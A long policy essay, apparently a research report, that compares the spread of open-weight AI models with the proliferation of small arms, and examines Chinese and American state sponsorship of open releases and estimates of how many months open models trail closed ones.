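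Probably few people would have missed Grok 2 if xAI had kept it, because by August 2025 they could already download DeepSeek's R1, a newer reasoning model with a looser licence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, a model published a year after its debut is about eight months behind the best open one, even if it debuted at the frontier. By the same reasoning, downloaders lost little when xAI failed to publish Grok 3 on time.

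But "superseded" means only that the developer has a newer model. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of model performance, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Grok 4.6 had replaced Grok 4.5, which was five weeks old. If SpaceX had applied Musk's rule to every numbered version, it would have published Grok 4.5 that month, well before the usual four-month gap had passed, and made a real difference to what people could download.

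So far, old models have mattered much less to the spread of AI than old rifles have to the spread of small arms. The most important open-weight releases, such as Kimi K3, have been new designs.

### How quickly old models lose value

A Kalashnikov can last up to 50 years. To estimate how many weapons past wars had left in circulation, Killicoat assumed that the stock loses 5 per cent of its importance each year, so half remains after about 14 years. The rifles in the study, most of them used, cost more on average in 2001–05 than in 1986–90.

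A model performs as well after ten years as on its first day, but the amount anyone would pay for that performance falls. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, so the same performance costs 92 per cent less after one year and over 99 per cent less after two. Even if the price only halves each year, as Zhu found by a different measure, it falls 75 per cent in two years. On Killicoat's assumption, a stock of rifles loses about 10 per cent in that time.

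Rifles hold their value because the technology is mature. A soldier with a new rifle has only a modest advantage over one with a rifle from the 1970s, and both pay about the same for ammunition. But an old AI model can cost more to run than a better new one. Grok 2's files take up about 500 gigabytes, and a full installation needs eight graphics processors with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Someone who can afford those processors has little reason to use them on a model from 2024, even though the weights are free.

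A company may still keep an old model that works well with its software, to avoid the trouble of switching, and many tasks don't need the best model. Mozilla writes that for tasks of under eight hours, either a leading open model or a closed one "does the job". For such work, an older model's price falls much faster than its usefulness.

### Second-hand chips

AI chips resemble rifles more closely than AI models do. A chip, like a rifle, is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time, and an owner who upgrades can sell the old ones. Someone who buys used chips can run published models on them but doesn't get access to any new model.

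AI chips lose value faster than rifles and more slowly than models. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which implies an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. A used P100 would have to sell for less than a thirty-seventh of its original price to be the better buy, and for even less once the buyer counts electricity, because older chips use more of it for the same work. This is only a rough guide to resale prices, since old chips can sell for much more when new ones are scarce or export controls keep them from some buyers.

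Used chips and old models can also make each other more useful. Grok 2 does not require especially modern processors, as Nvidia was already selling data-centre chips with 40 gigabytes of memory in 2020. As data centres replace such chips, smaller organisations could buy them to run models that were once available only through a developer's service. This would be cheap, but it would be possible only if one company had bought the chips and another had published the weights.

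### Whether an old model can still be dangerous

When xAI published Grok 2, some safety experts urged caution. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* links their concern to recent hateful outputs from Grok and to its tendency to consult Musk's posts on contentious questions. These are reasons to distrust what Grok writes, but they are weak evidence about whether an old model could help someone do serious harm.

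How dangerous a superseded model remains depends more on the kind of harm than on the model's age. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous in five years, unless governments have found a way to stop people from obtaining the materials. An old model's skill at finding software flaws matters less once defenders with newer models have fixed those flaws, though the model stays dangerous to anyone who doesn't update their software.

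An old model can also become more capable after its release if someone trains it further with newer methods or connects it to better tools. A safety test done at release may therefore underestimate what it can eventually do.

The marginal risk is greatest when a developer publishes the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold, and a rule like Musk's does nothing to prevent that. To avoid this, a developer would have to compare its old model with the open models already available, rather than with its own latest product.

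## State sponsorship of arms and of AI models

Arms smuggling was a traditional trade in Afghanistan when the Soviet Union invaded in 1979, so the rebels who fought the invasion could buy smuggled weapons. Foreign governments also supported them. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter secretly authorised the CIA to send them light weapons. Coll (1992), in *Anatomy of a Victory*, put American support over the decade at more than $2 billion in guns and money. Saudi Arabia matched the American contributions, and Pakistan's intelligence service handled day-to-day dealings with the rebels.

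### Chinese and Egyptian rifles for the Afghan rebels

The CIA bought assault rifles, grenade launchers, mines and anti-aircraft missiles for the Afghan rebels, mainly from the Chinese government. MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) adds that Egypt supplied Soviet-model weapons from its stocks and factories, and that the United States replaced those weapons with American equipment. In a press report of the time, *Arms for Rebels Siphoned Off*, two Westerners who had visited different rebel bases said that up to 70 per cent of the weapons there were Chinese. Khrushchev's arms policy had helped China and Egypt start making Kalashnikovs, so it was now helping to equip the Soviet Union's enemies.

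At first Washington limited what it sent. Senator Birch Bayh told The New Republic that the aim was to make the Soviets pay a significant price without provoking them to send more troops. But in 1984 Soviet forces turned to more aggressive tactics, and in March 1985 President Reagan changed the aim from harassing them to defeating them. Mohammed Yousaf, the Pakistani general who supervised the programme, told Coll that deliveries of arms and ammunition rose from 10,000 tons in 1983 to 65,000 tons a year by 1987. (He gave no figure for rifles.)

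The CIA's *The Insurgent Supply Network in Afghanistan* (1985) reports that, besides receiving foreign weapons, the rebels captured arms from Soviet and Afghan troops, stole them from rival groups, and got them from Pakistan's arms bazaars. Yet most fighters relied on the resistance parties in Peshawar, Pakistan, which handed out the foreign weapons. Groups with poor connections to those parties often went short, and some robbed other groups' caravans, so the market evidently did not make up for the lack of a patron.

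The comparison is imperfect because Pakistan decided in January 1980 to favour groups that would use the arms effectively, and a weak group might have struggled anyway. Cost also mattered, because transport became much more expensive with distance, so groups far from the border were poorly armed even when they had a patron.

Some of the weapons never reached the groups they were meant for, and this leakage enlarged the market that the patrons were meant to replace. The CIA thought that corruption and theft took 10 to 30 per cent of supplies and doubted rebel claims of up to 60 per cent, though it had some reason to prefer the lower figure because it was assessing its own programme. At the CIA's estimated rate, 6,500 to 19,500 tons would have gone astray in 1987. One distributor sold everything consigned to him over several months. Some weapons went to Pakistani dissidents, to India and to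 Iran's communist party, and a market in the Pakistani town of Dara sold the same models that the rebels carried.

After 2001 the United States sponsored the Afghan government, as did other countries. The Small Arms Survey counted more than 300,000 small arms and light weapons that other countries sent to Afghanistan between 2002 and 2021. When the government collapsed in August 2021, the Taliban took over its stocks. The Small Arms Survey (2025) found that the Taliban had tightened their control of these weapons, but that trafficking and donations to terrorist groups continued with some official consent. Speck (2024), in *SALW Proliferation and State Fragility*, blames both American mismanagement and the weakness of the Afghan state. Speck also notes that the Arms Trade Treaty does not expressly forbid states from arming non-state groups, largely because the United States objected.

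### The Islamic State's old rifles and new rockets

The best evidence of where weapons supplied by state sponsors end up comes from Iraq and Syria. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) describes how investigators spent three years following the front lines and examining what other forces had recovered from the Islamic State.

| | Weapons | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 1,832 | 40,984 |
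| Share of small arms and small-calibre ammunition in Warsaw Pact calibres | 97% | 87% |
| Share made in 2010 or later | under 2% | about 15% |

More than 60 per cent of the weapons dated from before 1990, although the investigators could date only 864 of them. At least 12 per cent had come from Iraqi state stockpiles. American-made weapons made up only 2 per cent, despite their prominence in the group's propaganda.

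The recent state purchases were mainly of ammunition and anti-tank weapons, which the United States and Saudi Arabia bought from Eastern European members of the European Union and passed on, apparently to Syrian rebels. In most of the American cases that Conflict Armament Research traced, the United States had signed a certificate promising not to transfer the goods without the seller's consent, but transferred them without telling the seller. Bulgaria exported one anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015, and Iraqi police recovered its tube from the Islamic State in Ramadi no more than 59 days later.

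In December 2014 Romania delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army. In June 2016 the Islamic State filmed a crate from that delivery among weapons it had captured from the New Syrian Army, a group the United States had armed and trained to fight it. Investigators found rockets with the same lot number near Fallujah and in Tal Afar and Mosul.

Conflict Armament Research concludes that foreign supplies to the Syrian factions gave the Islamic State far more weapons than battlefield capture alone could have done. Its own data hardly support this for rifles. It traced only items of particular interest, and even for these, governments identified the Iraqi government as the original buyer in 42 of their 67 replies. The conclusion is much stronger for anti-tank rockets, since nearly 40 per cent of those found in Iraq dated from 2014 or later. Without the American and Saudi purchases, the group would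 probably have had about as many rifles but fewer modern rockets. A patron adds most when a weapon is new and scarce, and adds little when decades of earlier supply have already filled the region with it, as happened with Kalashnikovs.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

China's support for open-weight models is less direct than an arms shipment. A company trains the model and decides whether to publish it, while the state affects the company's costs and whether it is allowed to publish. The company and the state have different motives.

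A company that is behind can get noticed by publishing its models. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said in March 2024 that a company with the leading model would be irrational to give it away and that "it's the laggards who might do that". Moonshot later became one of the best-known publishers of open weights. In 2025 Yang said that releasing a model openly brings in more customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes both interviews.

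Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said the company had realised that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its paid service. He also said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's closed service, so Zhipu had to publish its models to enter the US market. Cheung and Wang (2026) report his account in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

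Popular open models also help young companies recruit staff and raise money, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Alibaba earns its return by selling computing through its cloud business, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects free models to increase demand for it.

Scarce compute may also be a motive, but this is disputed. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model's weights so that others can run the model. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has published more than anyone, while smaller companies with fewer chips often tried to keep their models closed. They also cite spare capacity in Chinese data centres.

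But the pattern is less consistent than they suggest. ByteDance, another large company with its own infrastructure, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept its biggest models closed for months from late 2025. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted to subscribe to K3. A shortage of computing capacity probably matters to Moonshot but hardly at all to Alibaba.

### What the Chinese state wants and what it pays for

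The Chinese government hopes that free models will win it influence in developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will also accept the technical standards that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". The government also wants ministries, banks and the army to have models that they can run offline on secret data and that no foreign supplier can cut off. And it wants customers for Chinese chips. Cheung and Wang explain that once a model's weights are public, domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to run it well.

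Of these aims, only influence requires giving models to foreigners. Beijing could achieve self-reliance by having companies share their weights privately with Chinese ministries and chipmakers. It therefore has less reason to insist on worldwide release than the list of aims suggests, and could restrict exports of the best models while still getting much of what it wants.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Data centres in these provinces were only 20 to 30 per cent used. The Commission also reports that the government subsidises the use of models that are already cheap, and that local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in developing open-source AI. Some provinces issue vouchers for 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud computing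 costs of training a model, according to Kotasthane and colleagues, and a national fund raised $47.5 billion for semiconductors in 2024.

Most of this money makes AI cheaper in general and does not depend on developers publishing their models. Electricity costs the same whether a data centre runs an open model or a closed one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission observes that the growth in Chinese open models, from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, corresponds with state support. But the number of American open models rose from 213 to 622 over the same years without a comparable policy, so the correlation is weak evidence that subsidies caused the Chinese releases.

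### Xi's speech and Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai with 29 founding members.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance open source with security and control. Webster thinks the many observers who took Xi's speech as a firm commitment to open weights were wrong. Right after the phrase about open source, Xi turned to "security and controllability", and he ended by urging better safeguards against loss of control. The open-source phrase also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before companies had built today's language models.

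Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 within a day of the speech. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed companies to publish the weights of such a capable model. The Trump administration reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

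The Chinese government may have seen less risk. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such large models changed little for Chinese security, because few people have enough compute to run them at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models.

### Whether the releases needed the state

DeepSeek's R1, whose release led other Chinese companies to publish their models, apparently owed little to state direction. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party or the government was involved in the breakthrough, and they argue that officials saw the political value of open models only after R1 succeeded abroad. Zhipu gave commercial reasons for following DeepSeek, and American companies such as Meta and Nvidia have published models without Chinese state support. ByteDance keeps its models closed despite Beijing's encouragement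 to open them.

Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights, although it had kept its previous flagships closed. Ferrari connects the change with the speech, but it also came three days after K3, so Alibaba may only have been responding to a competitor. The company's managers and engineers had already disagreed in January about whether to publish everything or protect the income from paid access.

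The state may have contributed indirectly to the release of models by funding so many competing developers. Chinese regulators had registered 820 language models by early 2026. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that cheap state-backed capital produced too many developers, and that the resulting price war almost forced them to give models away to survive. If so, smaller subsidies would have meant fewer developers and less pressure to publish. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

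The releases did need the Chinese government's permission, since, as Webster points out, it could have stopped them by law or by other means. It was already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July, before it drafted controls in October. DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably have published models without its encouragement, though perhaps weaker ones, but they could not have kept publishing against its wishes. Its role differs from that of the US government in Afghanistan, where the CIA had to buy the weapons before anyone could hand them out.

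### Free models and the rest of the system

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating with AI models what it did with telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia a national network with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit, on terms no Western lender would match. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia could no longer do without ZTE, and it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power.

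With AI, the model is free, but a government that downloads one also needs chips, data centres, trained engineers and, before long, a newer model. According to Sharma, Chinese companies will sell these, and leaving will become harder as each client's software and staff adapt to Chinese products. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that consisted of a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. Huawei has launched a cloud centre in Egypt, together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. When DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

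These examples show that Chinese companies want to sell the whole system, but not that clients are unable to switch, as Sharma acknowledges. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models, and many African projects run on American clouds. Malaysia withdrew its announcement within a day under American pressure, which is stronger evidence of Washington's influence than of Beijing's.

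China also lacks the chips to exploit any dependence quickly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production remains limited. For now, a foreign government that downloads a free Chinese model may well buy American hardware from Nvidia to run it.

A client can keep running a model it has downloaded, so Sharma argues that it depends on the supplier for the next release, which the supplier can withhold. That would give China real leverage only if no other developer offered a comparable model and clients could not easily switch. Neither is true at present. The evidence would be much stronger if Southeast Asian developers stopped mixing Chinese and American models, or if a client gave up something to keep its access.

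### American sponsorship

The United States government promotes closed American systems abroad. Its AI Exports Program offers companies financing, diplomatic support and help with licences for foreign sales, and 78 companies had applied by July 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that many of the largest AI companies doubted the program would increase their sales much. Executives also worried about an order, since reversed, that had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models and had shown potential clients that Washington could block their access to American services.

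American companies need a sponsor less than Chinese ones do. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, according to one estimate quoted by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. The customers who might need state help are poorer governments that cannot afford American services. The programme could help them, but there is little sign so far that it has.

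The US administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, but a year later officials were considering restrictions on the Chinese models that dominate the field. The United States had open models of its own by then, including Nvidia's Nemotron series and Thinking Machines' Inkling, which has 975 billion weights. Ferrari called Inkling the strongest open release from a Western laboratory, but it trailed the best Chinese models.

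### The July letter and Anthropic's position

The possible restrictions prompted the industry letter of 24 July, whose first signatories were Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort and that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that customers who hold the weights cannot become captive to one provider. They accept that a developer loses control of a published model, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions. They also ask for more compute for start-ups and researchers and for public investment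 in shared data sets and tools, which is closer to sponsorship.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his July statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He objected to the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute.

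Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government could do this with open or closed models, and the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the Chinese army could use. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to stop large-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

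Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. But self-interest cannot fully explain the split, since OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models and signed the letter anyway. The two sides disagree about what to assume when nobody yet knows whether a new model is dangerous, rather than about a ban. The letter generally favors letting developers publish and dealing with demonstrated harms, while Amodei would have developers test first. Mandatory tests could delay or prevent some open releases, depending on what happened to a model that failed, which Amodei's statement does not specify.

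### When two patrons compete

Rivalry between patrons can increase the supply of arms well beyond what either first intended. In Afghanistan, the United States began with a limited arms programme and greatly expanded it after the Soviet Union changed its tactics. In Syria, Russia supplied the government while the United States and Saudi Arabia supplied its opponents, and the Islamic State took weapons from both sides. If the patrons of either side had supplied fewer weapons, the Islamic State would have had fewer to capture.

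Models differ from arms because one published copy can serve everyone. If China and the United States each release an equally good model, withholding one of them would have little effect on what users can do. A sponsor's decision to withhold its model therefore matters only to the extent that the model is better than the best remaining alternative, and only for as long as it stays better.

Kotasthane and colleagues use the term "compensation delay" for the time other developers would need to replace withheld models. If China restricted its models and others caught up within months, it would lose users and gain little leverage. A delay of 12 to 18 months would give it real bargaining power over countries that had built on Chinese models. Judging by Raschka's figures, the delay would probably be short, at least at first, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. Downloaders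 would lose less from American restraint in publishing weights, as long as the best open models were Chinese.

The delay could grow, however, if one patron's restraint led the other to hold back too. American companies have defended open weights partly because they fear losing users and developers to China. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, some American companies might stop too, while others might publish more to win over the users of Chinese models. The history of the rifle does not show which response is more likely, because an arms patron whose rival withdrew could also either supply less or take over the rival's client.

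Amodei acknowledges that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which means including China. He thinks Beijing might take part, at least to prevent biological attacks, which threaten China too. Some Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants the government to ban the publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Under an agreement limited to such models, neither the United States nor China would have to give up the ordinary models with which they compete for users.

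## How far freely available models trail the best closed ones

When one developer withholds a model, how much downloaders lose depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and each other. Recent estimates of the lag behind the best closed models range from about two to ten months.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most researchers measure the lag as the time between the first day a closed model scored as well as an open one and the day the open model's weights became public. Raschka did this with the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time designed by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 337. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had been available at that level for 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The best closed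 model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Raschka's figures for how far freely available models trailed the best closed ones at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that freely available models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or 7 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Seven points is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag was growing, because the uncertainty range for a single model's score is often about ten points wide.

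METR, a research group, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 4.4 months. It also estimates that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the lag would disappear in less than a year.

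A similar forecast has already failed. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would reach the frontier on the day that Raschka found them 93 days behind. The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could gain an advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users, which a developer with few users cannot easily copy.

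In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three periods, chose different tests for each, and timed how long open models took to match a landmark closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which started the period of reasoning models in September 2024. In the current period of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are little evidence for this trend, especially since they chose the landmarks and tests themselves.

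### The lag in cyber skills

The lag has usually been longer for hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models and puts the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

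AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from ones a person with a technical background could solve to ones that need an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at this work. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

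The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The table compares costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
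| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

Someone who waited four or five months for the open model therefore paid 60 to 98 per cent less for the same result. These savings apply only to tasks the cheaper model can do reliably. V4-Pro's attempt on the network cost only $1.19, but it achieved less.

AISI warned that its findings did not show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had greatly improved on earlier models' cyber skills in April 2026. Lambert dates Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, to August. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that GLM-5.3 was strong at carrying out complete attacks on software by itself, as was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. This does not mean that the two models would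 score equally on tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber skills and found GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months before. Epoch's index and AISI's tests differ, so Barry's result does not mean that the lag had grown since July.

A model that trails by this much can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

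### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the backward-looking method to the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis scale. Together with the other measurements, this gives four different lags for GLM-5.2.

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched or passed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
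| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Tests of agents (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The six-month figure depends partly on how Cloutier and colleagues defined the lag. They timed how long open models took to pass a chosen landmark, and GLM-5.2 may have passed it by a wide margin. The choice of test matters even more for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was only 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the smallest lag yaroslavvb found, but five months behind on AISI's short tasks.

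Public tests also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, or accidentally on its questions. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Part of that difference may come from how the tests are run. Testers often run Chinese models on third-party servers to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score.

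In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60 per cent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The company also added new tests and made others harder, so private questions may explain only part of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, came first among all models on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer terminal. But it scored 37 per cent on a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, while Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 68.

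Results from ordinary use also suggest that the indexes overstate how well open models perform. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave agents long, real tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model but only 13th overall. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

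All of these lags are measured against closed models that had been released or at least announced, but the laboratories have better ones internally. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of training for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Adding 114 days would roughly double a lag of three or four months. The extra delay matters for a contest between laboratories or governments, but less for a company deciding whether to rent a closed model or download an open one, since it can't rent an unreleased model.

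The backward-looking method shows how long ago closed models passed a level, not how long open models will need to reach today's best. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Epoch AI's results show a similar difference. It found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 8-point gap of early 2026 represents almost seven months of progress, not four. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with the best closed models available and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest American models. That is compatible with AISI's finding that the model was four to seven months behind.

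The backward-looking lag is more useful for judging who gets a capability and when, because it measures how long only closed models had reached a given level. A reasonable overall estimate is four to seven months, with shorter lags on public tests and longer ones on unfamiliar work.

### Months instead of years

A small actor that had to train its own model would wait much longer. By the waiting-time formula, an organisation with $1 million would need between 1.1 and 4.2 years to afford to train a model that costs $100 million today, depending on how fast the cost falls. The longest lag above is ten months, so an open-weight release saves this organisation at least a few months, and probably years. It saves much less time for a company with $30 million, which would wait only about four months if costs fell 60-fold a year.

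The comparison applies only to actors who need a copy of the model, since others can rent a closed one immediately. It also doesn't include the cost of the chips needed to run the copy.

The developers who publish these models are not small actors, but some get close to the frontier with surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5. Moonshot still came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index in less than six months. If better algorithms cut the compute needed 6-fold a year, a developer with one-eleventh of the compute would need 16 months to catch up. Even a 60-fold cut each year would mean a wait of seven months, longer than Moonshot took to come within two points.

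The difference may be due to errors in the estimates; Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may also have benefited from things the formula leaves out, such as good engineering, other developers' published methods, or distillation.

The low compute used to train leading open models is good evidence that advanced AI spreads because it is cheap. DeepSeek valued the training of V3 at $5.6 million, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same price per operation, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $10 million, not counting research, failed runs or staff. Many companies and nearly all governments could afford that, though far fewer have the expertise to spend it well. Cost explains how several developers can be only a few months behind the frontier, but not why they make their models available to download.

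### Who set the open-weight record

The organisations that did most to keep the lag short are those whose models beat every earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek held the record at the start of 2025. The table shows the later record holders on Epoch AI's index.

| Weights published | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | 142.2 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (updated) | Alibaba | 145.8 |
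| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.2 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 149.9 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.6 |

The four developers in the table are all Chinese. Two of them also made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are among the later leaders on the Artificial Analysis indexes. According to yaroslavvb, only 23 of 324 open-weight models have set a record on the Intelligence Index since 2023, so the short lag depends on a small share of releases.

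The order of the record holders means little. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3 by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and the leader can change with the index used. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that GLM-5 took the open-weight lead on the Intelligence Index in early 2026, while on Epoch's index it scored below Kimi K2.5. MiniMax was close behind the leaders. But no American or European developer appears to have held the record in either year.

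### If the leading developers had published nothing

These scores allow a rough estimate of what people could have downloaded if some developers had kept their models closed. For each case, the table gives the best remaining open-weight model and how long ago, as of the date shown, a closed model had reached the same level. The May estimates use Epoch's index, and the December estimates use Raschka's figures.

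| Who publishes | 29 May 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
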